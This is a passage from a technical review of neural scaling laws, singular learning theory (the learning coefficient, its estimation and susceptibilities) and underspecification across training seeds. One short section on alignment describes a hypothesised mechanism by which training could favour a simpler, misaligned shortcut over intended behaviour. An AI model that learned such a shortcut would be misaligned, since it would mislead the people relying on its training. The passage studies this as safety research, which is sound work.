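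With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the exponent is 0.25, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

The exponent also depends on the training procedure. Without a ridge, the learnabilities must sum to n, so k* grows in proportion to n and the error falls as n^(−(b−1)). In the example, the exponent doubles to 0.5, so four times the data halves the error. A theory that uses only statistics of the data cannot explain this difference.

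*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the argument to model size and training time. A model with N random features can learn roughly the first N eigenfunctions, which gives an error of N^(−(b−1)). The number of steps t replaces n/δ, so the error from limited training is t^(−(b−1)/a). When the two errors are balanced, the best number of steps grows as N^a, faster than model size. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette et al., 2024) adds the noise of stochastic gradient descent to a similar model. It finds several regimes with different exponents, depending on the spectrum, the target and which source of error dominates. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that some of these results conflict with the simple sum of two power laws.

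These models have fixed features, whereas language models learn theirs. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), Bordelon and his co-authors solved a linear network that learns features. If a fixed-feature model's loss falls with training time as t^(−x) and x is below 1, the feature-learning model's loss falls as t^(−2x/(1+x)), so an exponent of 0.25 becomes 0.4. For easier targets, with x above 1, feature learning leaves the exponent unchanged. Peraza Coppola and colleagues likewise found that weak nonlinear corrections to their model stop mattering with enough data.

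### Dimension, skills and interference

Another explanation, from Sharma and Kaplan, is based on the dimension of the data. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d, a model with N parameters can divide it into about N cells, each with a side of about N^(−1/d). A piecewise linear approximation to a smooth function has an error proportional to the side squared, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). A size exponent of 0.34 would require d to be about 12. The argument is hard to test on text, because sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious surface or dimension.

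*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that a model learns many discrete skills, starting with the most useful. If the k-th skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)), a model that has learned the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to n^(−s). If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, excess loss falls as N^(−s), where N is the number of parameters. If each skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples, D training tokens are enough for about D^(1/(1+s)) skills, so excess loss falls as D^(−s/(1+s)).

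The data exponent must therefore be smaller than the size exponent. Under the theory, Hoffmann's published size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, which is fairly close to the published 0.28. In the re-fit, however, the data exponent (0.367) is larger than the size exponent (0.347), contrary to the prediction. Because two fits of the same runs can give opposite results, these data are weak evidence for or against the theory.

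*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives an exponent for model width from the power law that word frequencies follow. Its model predicts each token from the previous one through a fixed random bottleneck, and the paper reports a close match on two text collections. The model isolates the effect of limited capacity but leaves out context beyond one token.

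Superposition can produce a power law in the loss without one in the data. A language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The squared overlap of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m. Liu and colleagues argued in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that this overlap makes part of the loss proportional to 1/m for a wide range of distributions of feature frequencies. The distribution then mainly affects the size of that part of the loss rather than its exponent.

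### Predicting an exponent from language statistics

Most of these theories explain an exponent after someone has measured it. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the data exponent from two statistics of the text. They considered models large enough and well enough tuned that only the amount of data limits the loss.

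Their central idea is that more data lets a model use tokens from further back. Consider pairs of tokens n positions apart. The researchers measured how much more or less often each pair occurs than chance would suggest, and took the largest singular value of the resulting matrix as the strength of the correlation. It falls with distance roughly as n^(−ρ) (they write β for this exponent). Counting pairs in a sample of P tokens has a random error of about 1/√P, so the correlation stands out from the noise only if

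n^(−ρ) > 1/√P, apart from a constant.

The greatest usable distance, or prediction horizon, therefore grows as P^(1/(2ρ)).

The other statistic is the conditional entropy Hₙ, the average uncertainty about the next token given the previous n. They assumed that it falls towards its limit as

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

If a model with horizon n makes nearly full use of the tokens within it, its loss is close to Hₙ. Substituting the horizon gives

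L(P) − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2ρ)).

With the values for TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 times as much data and, if H∞ is negligible, reduces the loss by 20%.

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes over the data separately for each amount of data. The table compares the predicted exponents, with standard errors, to the slopes of the measured learning curves, with 95% intervals.

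| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent ρ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2ρ) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | not given |

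The agreement is impressive for a formula with no constant fitted to the learning curves, but the formula is less precise as a forecast of the data required. If we ignore any floor on the loss, an exponent of 0.141 means that halving the loss takes about 140 times as much data, but moving the exponent one standard error either way gives a range of 65 to 390 times. The TinyStories slope also drifts downwards as the fit includes larger data sets. The researchers expect the formula to fail when the horizon approaches the longest context the model can use.

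The researchers ran a more demanding test, using separate learning curves for predictions from n = 1, 2, 3 or more previous tokens. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2ρ) should make all the curves coincide. They did coincide for the GPT-2-style models. For a Llama-style model on TinyStories, the curves matched best with ρ between 0.6 and 0.7, outside the range measured for ρ. A value of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, yet that model's overall learning curve was compatible with 0.185. The researchers do not explain this discrepancy.

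### Where the prediction depends on training

Cagnetta and colleagues obtained the correlation exponent by counting tokens, but there are far too many possible contexts to estimate the entropy exponent γ that way. Instead, they trained models on the same text and used the models' losses as estimates of Hₙ. The prediction therefore relies on a model trained on the largest data set, at the end of the learning curve it is meant to predict. For the central estimate on WikiText, they used only the first three values of n, because the others had not clearly converged. Other architectures gave consistent values of γ. A method based on counting matching passages did too, so an engineer might be able to estimate γ without training a network, although the main test used trained models.

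Neither the fit for γ nor the fit to the learning curves subtracts a floor, so both exponents are too low if the true floor is well above zero. They could still agree, because when the loss follows the entropy at the horizon, the floor flattens both curves by the same factor at matching points. But the common slope would then describe only the measured range, and extrapolating it to much larger data sets would be a mistake.

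There is a way to measure γ without knowing the floor. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured how much a language model's loss falls when its context doubles. The floor cancels in this difference, because

Hₙ − H₂ₙ ∝ (1 − 2^(−γ)) n^(−γ).

They found a power law over a wide range of lengths in long documents, which supports the form that Cagnetta's group assumed.

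The theory also assumes that models learn quickly within their horizon. If the remaining error within the horizon falls as P^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2ρ). In one GPT-2-style model, δ was larger than γ/(2ρ) for every context length up to 12 tokens. The researchers expect δ to be the smaller of the two for kernel methods and shallow networks, which would therefore have smaller overall exponents. Even their largest training sets gave a horizon of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, which is far shorter than the contexts current models use.

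### Power laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether scaling laws require power laws in the data. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 links and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to one of its neighbours, chosen with equal probability. The next point depends only on the current one, and correlations decay exponentially with distance along the sequence. A two-layer transformer learned to predict the next point.

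Its loss still followed power laws. The average exponent was 1.03 for model size with the amount of data held fixed, and 0.75 for data with model size held fixed. The power laws fit better than the best exponential curves, with mean squared errors about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

Estimating the same probabilities by counting transitions would also give a power law in the amount of data, D. The expected excess loss would be proportional to 1/D, because the variance of an average falls as 1/D. The transformer's excess loss falls more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75, which neither this argument nor the statistics of the graph explains. The size exponent is stronger evidence than the data exponent against theories that require power-law data, since counting has no equivalent of model size.

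The experiment refutes the idea that a power law in the loss must come from a power law in the data. It does not refute Cagnetta's formula for natural text. On the graph, looking back more than one step gives no new information, so extending the horizon cannot reduce the loss. The whole curve must therefore come from learning within the horizon, which the general version of the theory allows for through δ.

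The researchers then varied the complexity of the language. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the previous one. They next used text generated by transformers with one or two layers, and finally real web pages. They trained a two-layer transformer on each kind of text and used the smallest fitted loss floor as their estimate of the entropy.

| Training text | Estimated entropy, nats per token | Average size exponent | Average data exponent |
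|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Generated by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Generated by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Almost all the fall in the size exponent is between the first two rows, although the paper describes it as falling steadily with complexity. The exponent is 0.497 for text from a two-layer transformer and 0.501 for real text. A two-layer learner may be too small to exploit the difference between them, since text from a four-layer transformer also gave nearly the same results.

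All these runs used μP scaling. In a separate experiment on web pages with standard scaling, the size exponent was only 0.35. The batch size and context length also differed, so the change in scaling may not explain the lower exponent. The result is still a reason not to treat an exponent as a property of the text alone.

### Fixed exponents or changing ones

Liu and Gore take the opposite view, that generic mechanisms fix the exponents for large language models and that data and architecture affect mainly the coefficients. Their formula is

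L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ,

where τ is training time, m is width and ℓ is depth. They attribute the one-third power to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As predictions become confident, softmax makes the gradients shrink as a power law. The width term comes from superposition. The depth term assumes that layers make similar, partly independent corrections, whose errors average out.

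A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow together, N is proportional to m³, so the width and depth terms in the loss both fall as N^(−1/3). Training time is roughly proportional to data under suitable hyperparameters, which also gives a data exponent of one third. When compute C is split optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss then falls as C^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as much compute. This factor lies between the 49 and 91 given by the two sets of Chinchilla constants.

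Fits to four Pythia models that let the time exponent vary gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. The Pythia evidence for width and depth is weaker, since three constants were fitted to the losses at which six models levelled off. Data from the larger Chinchilla study and from the Farseer models also agree with the formula. However, the main fits fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and left out Chinchilla runs with too little data. They show that these exponents are compatible with existing runs, but other exponents may be too.

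Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta's values of 0.14 to 0.19 belong to an early stage of training, before predictions become confident, and that the exponent later rises to about one third. The missing floor could also explain the low values, because leaving it out makes any exponent look smaller. Longer learning curves on the same text, with the floor fitted, could distinguish between the two explanations. Subtracting the floor should raise the exponent over the whole curve if the missing floor is responsible, but the early part should keep its low exponent if Liu and Gore are right.

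### Scaling laws as predictive laws

Fitted scaling laws meet the first two of the four tests for a predictive law. Loss, parameters and tokens are measurable, provided everyone counts embeddings the same way, and engineers can make the prediction before the large run. The third test, accuracy on new runs, is harder to judge because the formula's typical error of 0.022 nats on the Chinchilla data comes from the runs used to fit it, and OpenAI published no numerical error for GPT-4. Fitted laws do worst on the fourth test, a stated range, because their constants change with the data, the training procedure and even the choice of runs. A useful forecast would have an error bar that includes the effect of changing the fitting range.

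Cagnetta's formula explains more about the exponent but is less useful to an engineer. It relates measurable quantities, and the paper reports its accuracy and the limits of the experiments. In the main test, however, the entropy exponent came from a trained model, so the prediction was not made fully in advance of training. The formula also gives only the slope of the learning curve, not its height, so forecasting a run's loss requires at least one measured loss.

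## Singular learning theory and measurements of loss geometry

Scaling laws describe a model by its number of parameters, which is the same for every network with a given architecture, regardless of what the network has learned. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, replaces this count with a number that depends on the solution. This number, the theory's central quantity, measures how much of the weight space around the solution does almost as well.

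### Why counting parameters fails

In classical statistics, a model with d parameters has d independent ways to change its predictions, so d is a sensible measure of complexity. A neural network with d parameters has fewer independent ways to change its predictions. For example, the output of f(x) = abx depends only on the product ab, so changing either weight has the same kind of effect, and if b is 0, changing a has no effect. Similarly, in a larger network, when all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output.

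Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a first-order effect on them. Other models, including neural networks, are singular. In a singular model, the number of parameters that matter depends on what the model has to learn. For example, suppose a model's predictions depend only on the product ab of two weights, a and b. If the correct value of ab is 1, the weight settings that fit perfectly form a smooth curve. If it is 0, they form a cross made of the two axes, and there is a larger volume of nearly perfect settings around the centre of the cross than around a point on the curve.

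### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at that minimum. Watanabe proved that, as ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. Watanabe's original definition of λ covers the whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts this definition to the neighbourhood of a single solution, so that λ can describe one trained network.

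The table gives three cases in which each weight lies between −1 and 1.

| Loss above the minimum | Volume V(ε) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)² | ε^(1/2) × [4 + 2 ln(1/ε)] | 1/2 | 2 |

For w², the weight has to lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. For w⁴, the limits are the fourth root of ε on either side of 0. The third case, (w₁w₂)², comes from the network abx when the correct product of its two weights is 0. For a given w₁, |w₂| can be at most √ε/|w₁|, and integrating the resulting widths over w₁ produces the logarithm. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the volume shrinks by a factor of 100 for w², 10 for w⁴ and about 55 for (w₁w₂)². A smaller λ therefore means more volume near the minimum. If m is 1, halving ε adds λ bits to the description of the near-optimal region.

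When the loss is quadratic in all d parameters, λ is d/2, half the classical parameter count. Each unused parameter lowers λ by 1/2, and a parameter that affects the loss only through its fourth power contributes 1/4. When the loss is a product of even powers, λ is 1 divided by the largest power, and m is the number of parameters with that power. For other smooth losses, which can be much more complicated, a theorem from algebraic geometry guarantees changes of variables that turn them into such products. The rule for λ then needs a correction for how the change of variables stretches volumes.

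The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for both w² and 100w², although the second is 100 times as sharp, so λ does not measure curvature. In the network abx, where the correct value of ab is 1, rescaling a and b while keeping their product at 1 changes the sharpness but leaves λ at 1/2. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of variables leave λ unchanged, so the rescaling objection to sharpness does not apply to it.

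### The free-energy formula

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution φ over the parameters and uses n examples to update it to a posterior. The posterior probability of a region of parameter space is proportional to exp(−F), where the free energy F is

F = −ln ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw.

L(w) is the training loss, measured as cross-entropy. Parameters whose loss is well over 1/n above the minimum contribute little to the integral, which is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), where w* is the minimum. Since V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ), taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

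F ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n.

A multiplicity above 1 subtracts (m − 1) ln ln n, and the remaining terms do not grow with n.

The formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that changes with the amount of data. The posterior favours the solution with the lower free energy. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and a λ of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.4 and a λ of 50. The amount of data determines which of the two the posterior favours.

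| Examples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, accurate solution | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 745 | overwhelmingly for the simple one |
| 3,000 | 1,580 | 1,600 | about 600 million to 1 for the simple one |
| 3,500 | 1,832 | 1,808 | about 17 billion to 1 for the accurate one |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,461 | overwhelmingly for the accurate one |

The two solutions are equally probable when n/ln n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 40/0.1 = 400, which gives n ≈ 3,230. Almost all the probability moves from one solution to the other within a few hundred examples.

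If the two solutions have equal loss, no switch occurs. The log odds in favour of the simple solution are then 40 ln n, so more data of the same kind strengthens the preference.

### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues sample weight settings near the trained weights w*. The probability of a setting is proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), multiplied by a term that keeps the samples close to w*. The constant β is usually 1/ln n. If volume grows as ε^λ, the average loss of such samples exceeds the minimum by λ/(nβ). Rearranging gives the estimator

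λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, so samples that average 0.05 above the minimum give an estimate of about 54.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

−(s/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance s,

where s sets the step size and γ the strength of the pull back towards w*. The gradient comes from a mini-batch, so a step takes about as much computation as a training step.

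Deep linear networks can be used to test estimates of the learning coefficient, λ, because mathematicians have calculated its exact value for them. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. When ResNet18, a standard image network, was trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached zero training loss. These changes also affect other properties, such as sharpness, so the experiment does not show that a lower λ caused the better accuracy. The true values of λ for ResNet18 are unknown, so only comparisons between similar runs are informative.

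### Stages of learning in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the λ curve, then looked for changes in what the model did and how it worked. Many of these changes involved attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

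| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model predicts each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads learn to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads complete the induction circuit |

The induction circuit continues repeated sequences. If "Prior Art" appeared earlier in a text and "Prior" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Art". The researchers found no significant change in a fifth stage, after step 17,000.

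A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to fit a straight-line relationship from examples in its input. During the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, and by step 40,000 it was using them well. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The estimated λ fell sharply over this period, and many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. Measures based on the Hessian did not show clear stage boundaries. The decline on unusually large inputs is the most interesting result for safety, because average performance did not reveal it.

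The evidence is suggestive, but the researchers searched for changes after drawing the boundaries, which makes a match easier to find. Repeated runs gave similar stages, although Hoogland and colleagues describe the results as two case studies and do not claim that changes in λ cause changes in behaviour. They also cannot fully explain the falls in λ. In the usual account, learning moves towards more accurate and more complex solutions, so λ should rise. The free-energy formula allows λ to fall at constant loss, since that also lowers F, but it does not predict when this will happen.

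### Susceptibilities

A single λ for the whole network does not show which part is responsible for a change. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measured how each attention head responds to a small change in the data. The change consists of mixing a fraction h of new data, such as computer code, into the original distribution. If φ is the rise in loss when only one head's weights move away from their trained values, that head's susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ.

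Estimating it does not require retraining, because it equals

−Cov(φ, loss on the new data − loss on the original data),

where the covariance is over samples near the trained weights. The new data can also be a single token in its context. A negative value, relative to the head's average, means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable. The researchers conclude that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses it.

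They calculated these values for the 16 heads of a 3-million-parameter transformer, using 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, and then looked for the combinations of heads that accounted for most of the variation. The largest reflected the division of text into words and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others in all four training runs. It explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variation, but a small component can still be meaningful. Earlier work had identified this circuit, so the result shows that the method can recover a known structure but is weaker evidence that it can find unknown ones.

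### Larger models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied the estimator to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They proved that, for n independent examples from a source the model can represent exactly, some code needs only about λ ln n nats more than the shortest possible average description of the data. Those extra nats mostly describe the model. This connects λ to description-length bounds, because a solution's weights can be specified less precisely when more of the settings around it are near-optimal.

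The researchers then measured how far they could compress the models before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger estimates of λ were generally harder to compress. When the researchers compressed the models by rounding the weights, the relationship was linear over much of training. Because the true λ of these models is unknown, this agreement is a useful independent check on the estimates, though it supports the ordering of the models more than the absolute values.

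Researchers have also measured susceptibilities in larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and found 510 clusters. The tokens in these clusters also stayed close together in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Clustering tokens directly in the larger models produced only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling is harder in more dimensions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) also studies models of this size, which are still far smaller than the largest language models.

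### Possible uses in alignment

Many of these researchers work at Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue that most alignment methods work by changing the training data, which affects a model's internal structure only indirectly. The free-energy formula suggests one way this indirect approach could fail. The intended behaviour might have the lowest loss but require many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a simpler, misaligned shortcut has a slightly higher loss and a much lower λ. With too little data, Bayesian inference would favour the shortcut even though the intended behaviour fits the data best.

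They hope to use the theory to interpret a model's structure and to choose data that produces a desired structure. The UK government's AI Security Institute has related questions in its research agenda. Its *Learning Theory* asks whether λ, measured during pretraining or fine-tuning, could predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty, and whether susceptibilities could help to find the change in training data that would produce a given change in behaviour.

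The shortcut argument describes a possible mechanism. Applying it to a real model would require the loss and λ of both the intended behaviour and the shortcut, which the paper does not measure. Hoogland's stages are also far from the forecast the institute wants, because the researchers identified them after training.

### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe the Bayesian posterior, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent. The posterior gives weight to every region of parameter space according to its free energy, but gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy.

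Proponents reply that Bayesian inference and stochastic gradient descent behave similarly in experiments. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studied small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their inputs. Under both methods, the networks switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, with sudden changes in the estimated λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Liam Carroll and co-authors on transformers that learn linear regression. Training first approached a general solution with a lower λ, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher λ, which is the order expected if training steps play the role of n.

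Given this reply, the theory is a reasonable source of hypotheses about training, but the match comes from small models, and nobody has derived a rule for converting training steps into an equivalent sample size n. Lau and colleagues accept that only the Bayesian case has a rigorous basis. The objection applies less to the estimator, because the volume around a set of weights is well defined however training found them.

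### Dependence on the sampler's settings

Estimates of λ depend on the step size, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights, the value of β and the number of samples. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the settings for five experiments, and the step sizes differ by a factor of 300. In the autoencoder study, a badly chosen step size let the sampler move to a different solution with a lower loss. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge. The paper's exact algorithm covers only polynomials in two variables, so it is useful for test cases but not for networks.

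The choice of β is also a problem. Hoogland's group found that the sampler worked better with nβ = 100/ln 100, or about 22, which is based on the batch size. The standard choice would have given more than 70,000 for their text collection. The lower value lets the samples move much further from the trained weights, whereas the definition of λ concerns ever smaller neighbourhoods. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) justifies other values of β with a theorem of Watanabe's, but the theorem covers fixed multiples of 1/ln n. If nβ stays at 22 as n grows, β is not such a multiple.

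The best replies are empirical. The estimator matched the exact values for deep linear networks, and in Pythia models it agreed with compressibility, a measure that involves no sampling. Researchers can also keep the settings fixed and compare checkpoints of one model. These replies reasonably support relative comparisons, but a safety threshold set at a particular value of λ would mean little without the settings that produced it.

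### What a complexity number leaves out

In a 2023 critique, Joar Skalse argued that a preference for low λ does not explain why networks learn simple functions, because λ measures complexity relative to the network itself. Lau and colleagues agree, and illustrate the point with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ × (a simple function) + (1 − w⁸) × (a random lookup table).

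Near w = 1, where the model computes the simple function, the loss is quadratic and λ is 1/2. Near w = 0, where it computes the lookup table, the loss grows as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. Bayesian inference with this model is therefore biased towards the lookup table. Lau and colleagues conjecture that real networks are different because their weights act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions.

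Even a perfect measurement of λ would not identify the function a network has learned. In the two-weight model with one training example, every exact fit has a λ of 1/2, because the loss is quadratic in one direction and flat in the other, but these fits make very different predictions for new inputs. Susceptibilities provide more detail by connecting parts of a network to particular tokens, but researchers still have to work out what these connections mean and whether they hold for inputs outside the sample.

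## Experiments on what a network learns when the training data do not settle it

Two networks can fit the same training data, reach the same test loss and still compute different functions. In the two-weight model, this happens if every training and test input is a multiple of (2, 1) and the outputs scale in proportion to the inputs. Every exact fit to the training data then also has zero test loss, and the fits' predictions differ only on inputs from outside the source, such as (1, 3).

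### Runs that differ only in their seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on fresh data from the training source. To look for this, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. They also fine-tuned a larger network called BiT 30 times from a single pretrained model. The table gives mean accuracies, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

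| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's score on ordinary images did not help predict its score on corrupted ones, since none of the correlations differed clearly from zero. Average accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied, but two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same categories. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because models that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers.

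Variation between runs distinguishes underspecification from a flaw in the data. As an example of flawed data, D'Amour's group cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks predict cancer in the training data, so every well-trained run should learn to use them. When the problem is underspecification, only some runs behave as intended in the new setting, though all of them score alike on the usual test.

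Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a much larger effect in small transformers trained on an artificial language. The text consists of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gives their coordinates. Yang and Park pretrained 278 models with different seeds, and the final losses fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model got 89% of new examples of this kind right. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across models.

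Pretraining loss explained only 17% of this variation, and only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best. The cause was how the models represented the cities internally. Adding each city's true coordinates to the internal features raised accuracy on mixed examples from 17% to 90%, whereas adding shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. Training two poor models to copy a good model's internal features raised their later accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs left it at about 7%, although their next-token predictions became closer to the good model's.

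In the same paper, Yang and Park tested Pythia language models, which have ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, the models had to combine two facts they had only seen separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. Copying a good seed's features helped here too, but only in the deep layers. Yang and Park traced the variation to the pretrained features but could not find a property of those features that reliably identifies the good runs in advance.

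On ordinary text, larger models may be less sensitive to the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grow more alike late in training, while those of smaller models do not. But the city experiment shows that models can agree on most next tokens and still generalise very differently after fine-tuning.

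Some abilities appear in one training run but not in another. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models 80 times and continued training on news mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one scoring near zero because it never learned the answer format and one scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25% or more. The average score over seeds can therefore rise smoothly with model size while the scores of single runs jump. A scaling law for such an ability would have to predict both the probability that a run acquires it and the score of the runs that do.

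When training stops can matter as much as the seed. In the grammar tasks of *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), some runs kept switching between competing rules for unfamiliar sentences while their accuracy on familiar ones stayed steady. Safety measurements also vary between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds, and in the most extreme case their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

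### Sampling networks at random

When many functions fit the training data, the architecture or the update rule must favour some of them. According to the volume hypothesis, which resembles Wilson's suggestion about simple solutions, the architecture does this because weight settings that generalise well take up most of the region of weight space that fits the training data. One can test this by drawing weights at random, keeping only the networks that fit every training example, and comparing them with trained networks.

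Early results conflicted. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used gradient-free search methods on small training sets and reported test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew networks at random and found that they generalised worse than trained ones. They attributed the earlier result to the initialisation and the scaling of the loss. Their own test could use at most 32 examples in two categories, because a random function fits 32 such labels with probability one in 4.3 billion and larger sets soon become impossible.

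Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples in ten categories with networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Such a network has a finite number of settings, but far too many to list, so the researchers estimated how many have each combination of training and test accuracy. They used a random walk through the settings that penalises a combination more each time it is visited. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the researchers can work out from the penalties how common each one is. For the smallest of three architectures, the table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training data exactly with the accuracy that gradient descent achieved.

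| Data set | Training images | Random exact fit | Gradient descent | Error rate of random fit ÷ gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
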